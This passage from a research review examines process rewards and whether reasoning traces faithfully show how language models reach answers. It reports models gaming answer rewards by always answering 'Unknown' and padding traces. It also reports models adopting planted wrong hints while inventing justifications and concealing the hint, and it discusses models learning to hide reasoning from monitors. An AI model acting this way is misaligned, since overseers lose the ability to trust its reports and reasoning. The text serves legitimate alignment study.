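The gain of almost 24 points in the first row is partly due to a weak baseline, because training on answers alone left that model worse than before. The other two gains, 1.4 and 3.8 points, are probably a better guide to the method's effect. Even these can't be attributed to the step scores alone, since the method also includes the rewritten continuations and both penalties. Nie and colleagues also limited responses to 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B averaged about 1,800 tokens when trained on answers alone, so some of its traces were probably cut off.

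The 1.5B model also improved on mathematics, although its training questions were about passages of text. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 78.4%, compared with 71.8% after training on answers alone. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to write sentences that a checker would mark as supported.

Other comparisons with answer-only training also found modest gains, including Ding and colleagues' work on splitting traces and the Thinking Reward Model. All of these studies based part of the reward on the answer. There is therefore better evidence for adding step scores to answer checking than for using them alone, which worked in PURE but failed in both of Tiwari and colleagues' runs.

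Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a much less encouraging result in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They created two sets of problems that require long chains of deduction. In one, the model works out the price of a dish from a series of price comparisons, and in the other it decides whether a conclusion follows from a list of if-then statements. About half the problems in each set lack the information needed to solve them, and the model has to recognise which ones. When they trained three small Qwen models on answers alone, all three learned to respond "Unknown" to every price problem, which is right exactly half the time.

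They then tried many kinds of process reward:

- They split traces at sentences, at line breaks, or at explicit step tags.
- They scored steps with a language-model judge, with a program that checked intermediate prices, or with measures based on entropy.
- They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, or combined the two rewards with weights.

None of these gave a useful learning signal for any of the three models on either set of problems. Unclear step boundaries can't be the whole explanation. The instructions for the price problems asked for atomic steps, each deriving one dish's price for the first time, so a program could identify the steps and their correct results.

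The result is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues give no figures for these attempts. Their list also doesn't include a PRM trained on step labels. One possible explanation is that the problems were too difficult at the start. The price problems needed between 5 and 14 steps, and without training the models solved almost none of the answerable ones that needed more than six. If all attempts go wrong at about the same point, their step scores barely differ, and GRPO gives the model little to learn from.

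The methods that worked support this explanation. When Liu and colleagues added one correct worked solution to each group of attempts, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the price problems rose from 50.0% to 99.3%. Training it on easier problems first, with rewards for answers alone, gave 97.1%. Both methods ensured that the model had some successful solutions to learn from. But checking intermediate prices should have given a model credit for getting even the first step right. Similar partial credit from Ali and colleagues' solver did help small models. Without the results of the failed runs, we can't tell whether the models rarely got the first step right or whether the rewards were poorly designed.

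## Whether well-scored steps show how the answer was reached

If step rewards work as intended, a policy learns to write valid steps in a sensible order, one inference at a time, and a reader can check its traces line by line. This doesn't guarantee that the traces are *faithful*, meaning that their steps reflect what produced the answer.

The problem about Pip shows how reasoning steps can be coherent without being faithful. A language model was trained on a lot of text about wrens, so it could reach "yes" as soon as it processes the question. It might then write the two familiar lines because solutions usually contain lines like these.

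| What produced the answer "yes" | What the policy wrote | Coherent | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working through both inferences | "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird. Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers." | yes | yes |
| Remembering that wrens have feathers | The same two lines | yes | no |
| Assuming that Pip flies and that all flying animals have feathers | "Pip can fly, and everything that flies has feathers." | no | yes |
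| Remembering that wrens have feathers | "Pip can fly, and everything that flies has feathers." | no | no |

The first two rows contain the same text. A PRM receives only the problem and the text, so it has to give both traces the same scores, however good it is. Its scores could still be indirect evidence of faithfulness if policies that write coherent steps usually rely on those steps to reach their answers, but that needs testing.

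### From good steps to trustworthy reasoning

The argument that rewarding coherent, atomic steps makes reasoning trustworthy has three premises:

1. The scorer detects coherence and atomicity.
2. Training on its scores improves these qualities and not just their appearance.
3. Coherent text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Trained scorers often fail to detect circular arguments and missing premises, which weakens the first premise. Policies that learned to pad their traces are counterexamples to the second. Better scorers and reward formulas could repair both, but they wouldn't establish the third.

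The best theoretical argument for the third premise is based on a limit in how language models compute. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a model does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token it produces. Some problems need more steps as they get longer, and a model can't solve these reliably in one pass. Writing the steps out lets it store a partial result, read it back and continue. When such a problem is long enough, some of the computation therefore has to go through the text.

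This doesn't help with short problems, which the model may be able to solve in one pass. Even on long problems, it shows only that the model needs the text, not that the model uses each sentence as a reader would expect.

Nwadike and colleagues propose testing whether a model relies on a step by changing the step and checking whether the answer changes in a predictable way. If the answer stays the same however the steps are changed, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

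### Cutting the trace short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran a test of this kind on models trained only for right answers. Their first measure, *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), cuts a trace of *T* tokens after each token *k* and makes the model answer immediately. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that it gives its original answer at that point, and *p*(full) the probability after the complete trace. Then

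CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*(full)),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.18 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.98, and 0.60 for 0.02 and 0.98. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 before the first step and keeps it there has a CIR of 0.

The second measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), tests whether someone else could get the answer from the steps. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads the rest and answers twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

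SR is a rough measure. It measures whether the two answers agree, not whether they are correct. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can score 1 even when steps are missing. A sound trace could also score 0 because it never restates what the question asked.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Each measure held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks, so answer-based training doesn't generally weaken the link between steps and answers. It doesn't reliably create one either, since 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1 at the end of training.

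Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but only weakly with gains in CIR (0.17, which could be chance). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues take a CIR near zero to mean that the model had in effect chosen its answer before it started to reason. To check this, they trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't. Where at least one measure had ended higher, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. This fits the theoretical argument, since steps seem to affect the answer mainly on tasks that the model can't do as well without them.

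A low CIR can still mean either that the model didn't use its steps or that it had two ways to reach the same answer. For example, if the model has stored the fact that wrens have feathers and also derives it in its steps, deleting those steps won't change the answer, even though they may have contributed to it. In either case, the trace leaves out something that was enough to produce the answer.

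### Making the steps matter

In the same study, training on examples of good reasoning raised both measures and accuracy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and collected worked traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. They trained the model to imitate the traces, without the final answers, and then rewarded it for right answers as before. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 with no examples. Accuracy rose from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

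On a matrix-transformation task, answer-based training alone had raised accuracy while the traces shrank to vague plans. After the model was trained to imitate examples, its traces listed each operation and the resulting matrix. This is the best evidence here for the third premise, because the model came to rely on its steps after it learned to write explicit ones, even though nobody rewarded it for relying on them. But the examples may also have taught it a new method for the task at the same time as they taught it to write more clearly.

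The other remedy needs no examples. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added one of the measures to the answer reward:

*R* = *R*(answer) + SR, or *R* = *R*(answer) + CIR.

Each addition raised the measure it rewarded and generally raised the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same. The stable accuracy is somewhat surprising, because under the first formula a wrong answer with an SR of 1 gets the same reward as a right answer with an SR of 0.

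A policy could raise SR just by copying the question into its trace, since the second model would then always have the question. The researchers therefore also computed a stricter version of SR, after deleting paraphrases of the question from the trace. This version also rose, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

### Scrambling the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, dispute that CIR is a good training reward. Cutting a trace short removes information as well as reasoning, so a policy can raise its CIR by writing so little useful content that its answer is close to a guess and changes easily wherever the trace is cut. CIR also discourages checking, because every token after the answer is fixed adds a zero to the average. A trace that finds the answer halfway through and then verifies it gets about half the CIR it would have had by stopping there.

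Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, produced traces averaging 316 tokens when trained with CIR as an added reward, compared with 1,890 when trained with the answer reward alone. Only 30% of the CIR model's traces explicitly derived the answer. However, the damage depended on the training problems. In training on a single kind of number puzzle, adding CIR led to higher accuracy on new puzzles than the answer reward alone (43.4% against 39.2%).

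Their alternative keeps every step and changes only the order. CRoS treats each line of the trace as a step and makes two shuffled copies. Each copy has to be thoroughly out of order. In a four-step trace, for example, at least three of the six pairs of steps must be reversed. A model then computes ℓ, the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer, after the original trace *s* and after each shuffled copy *s̃*:

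*F* = ℓ(*s*) − average of ℓ(*s̃*).

If ℓ is −0.2 with the steps in order and −0.9 and −1.1 in two shuffled orders, *F* is 0.8. A larger drop in ℓ means the answer depends more on the order of the steps.

Training uses *F* only to rank the right answers to each problem. The right answer with the highest *F* gets a bonus of 0.3, the one with the lowest loses 0.3, and the others get evenly spaced amounts in between. Wrong answers get no bonus.

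Shuffling connects this reward to coherence, because a shuffled trace often uses results before deriving them. But the reward also favors single chains of reasoning, which a test of coherence shouldn't do. Independent steps can be reordered without harm, so a trace with two separate lines of argument loses less from shuffling than a single chain, even if the policy relied on both.

A more basic limit is that ℓ is computed by a frozen copy of the policy from before training. *F* therefore measures how much the order of the steps affects the original model when it reads the trace, not how much it affects the trained policy that wrote it. The two models are probably similar early in training, but nothing in the reward keeps them similar. CIR, by contrast, measures how much the policy itself depends on its steps.

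Yu, Chen and colleagues argue that CRoS is less sensitive than other measures to information in the trace. They tested this by inserting, at various positions, a sentence that gives away the answer. The CRoS score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, while a measure based on planted errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. But CRoS scores were much lower overall, and the highest was about 70% above the lowest, compared with 50% for the other measure, so the result doesn't clearly favour CRoS.

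### Owning up to a hint

To test faithfulness, the CRoS researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint read, "A Stanford professor indicates that the answer is 32." Others appeared as metadata, as part of a grading program or as information from unauthorised access to a system. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had clearly influenced it, so a judge checked whether the trace acknowledged that influence.

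The table compares models trained with different rewards. Accuracy is measured on five kinds of puzzle that didn't appear in training. Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with the hint, averaged over the four types.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Acknowledged the hint | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| Answer | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Answer and CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
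| Answer and SR | 43.8% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Answer and CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

The CRoS model acknowledged hints far more often than the others. On a stricter count, which included only traces that named the hint's source or the answer it supplied, it still led 26.0% to 13.3%. In one example, the question was which number follows −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the hint suggested 0. All the models switched from 1 to 0. Most invented a pattern to justify this, but the CRoS model wrote that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer".

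Even so, the CRoS model didn't mention the hint in about two thirds of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. It also followed hints more often than any other model. If sycophancy is the share of questions on which a model adopts the hinted answer, the CRoS model followed a hint without mentioning it on about 14% of questions (0.218 × 0.66), compared with about 11% for the model trained on answers alone and 8% for the starting model. These estimates are rough because they multiply averages, but they suggest that such answers were more common after CRoS training.

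After training, the model also declined unanswerable questions less often. On one set of these questions, the refusal rate fell from 11.3% to 4.0%. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is also more likely to follow whatever the trace contains.

The accuracy gain is smaller than it appears in the table, where it was measured on 500 problems. On a larger test of 2,500 problems, the lead over the answer reward alone shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3. A 12B model from the same family also scored 3.0 points higher on average with CRoS than with the answer reward alone, though slightly lower on the hardest puzzles.

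"Faithful" can mean that the written steps affect the answer, or that the trace mentions everything important that affected the answer. In the CIR row, a reward for the first made the model worse at the second. Nwadike and colleagues cite an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that tests with hints often confuse the two, because a hint can affect the answer through the written steps without the model ever mentioning the hint.

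A hint toward a wrong answer also makes unfaithfulness easier to catch. A model trained with planted errors had to find the probability of two heads in six coin flips. It wrote 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625 = 0.24609375, which matches the hint, but the true product is 0.234375. A PRM that checks arithmetic could flag that line without access to the hint, because any derivation of a wrong answer must contain a mistake. If the hint had been right, the model could have followed it and still written a flawless derivation, which no check of the steps would have flagged.

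### Whether to score private reasoning

Before they answer, models trained to reason write a long trace that isn't addressed to the user. Researchers disagree about whether developers should score this trace during training.

One side wants steps that people can check. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a right answer shows little about how a model works or why it fails, and that most outsiders can't inspect a leading model's internal activations, so the written trace is the best available evidence. They accept that traces are often unfaithful, but treat this as a problem to measure and reduce. The two studies by Yu and colleagues partly support this view, because both found that a reward can strengthen a link between steps and answers.

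The other side fears that penalising bad reasoning in a trace may teach a model to stop writing that reasoning down without changing its behaviour.

OpenAI has taken the second position. On 29 September 2026, after a series of security incidents with its agents, it set out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. It also advises developers to penalise models that exploit their test environments. A grader can penalise this behaviour by looking at actions and results.

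Applied to the private trace, this rule would exclude most training methods that use PRMs, since a PRM is an automated grader that reads the reasoning. Taken literally, it would also exclude CIR and CRoS, but neither penalises particular thoughts, so they may put less pressure on a model to hide its thoughts. The rise in acknowledged hints under CRoS suggests this, but the test covered only hints, in small models. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment, so a developer could still use a PRM to choose among finished solutions.

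OpenAI leaves the trace alone because it wants to read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. It reports that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't seem to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* adds that current models have difficulty controlling what they write in the trace. These findings are reassuring about current models, but by themselves they don't show what would happen if developers rewarded particular steps.

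Monitorability is also a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A trace used to detect cheating must reveal the plan to cheat, but the rest can be incomplete or badly ordered. A rambling trace could therefore be very useful to a monitor and still get low scores from a PRM.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, which would give outsiders some independent evidence where so far they have had mostly OpenAI's own measurements.

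### Text written for a reader

Much of this dispute doesn't apply when the scored text is written for someone else to read. The verifier that Shao and colleagues built for DeepSeekMath-V2 grades finished proofs. It doesn't matter whether a proof's author found it by insight, by trial and error or in a book. The third premise isn't needed here because nobody is using the proof as evidence of how the model thinks.

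An explanation can either give a reason why an answer is right or describe how the model reached it. A reader can judge the first kind, such as "Pip has feathers because Pip is a bird and all birds have feathers," as they would a proof. The second kind, such as "I answered yes because I worked it out from your three facts," is a claim about the model that can be false even if the working contains no errors.

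| Objection | Private reasoning | Proof, or reasons why an answer is right | Account of why the model gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer may miss broken logic | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Training may improve only the appearance | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The text may not reflect what produced the answer | Applies if people use it as evidence of this | Doesn't apply | Applies |
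| Scoring may hide signs of bad behaviour from a monitor | Applies directly | Applies only indirectly | Applies if the monitor relies on the account |

The entry says "only indirectly" because one model usually writes both the proof and the private reasoning. If training teaches the model to leave details that look bad out of its proofs, it could start leaving them out of its private reasoning too, even if no grader reads that reasoning. A developer who scores proofs would therefore still need to check whether the private reasoning stays informative.

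Coherence and atomicity are most clearly worth rewarding in the proof column, where small steps in the right order help a reader verify the argument, regardless of how the model found those steps. In private reasoning, the same reward could discourage false starts and half-formed guesses, which may show the most about how the model reached its answer.
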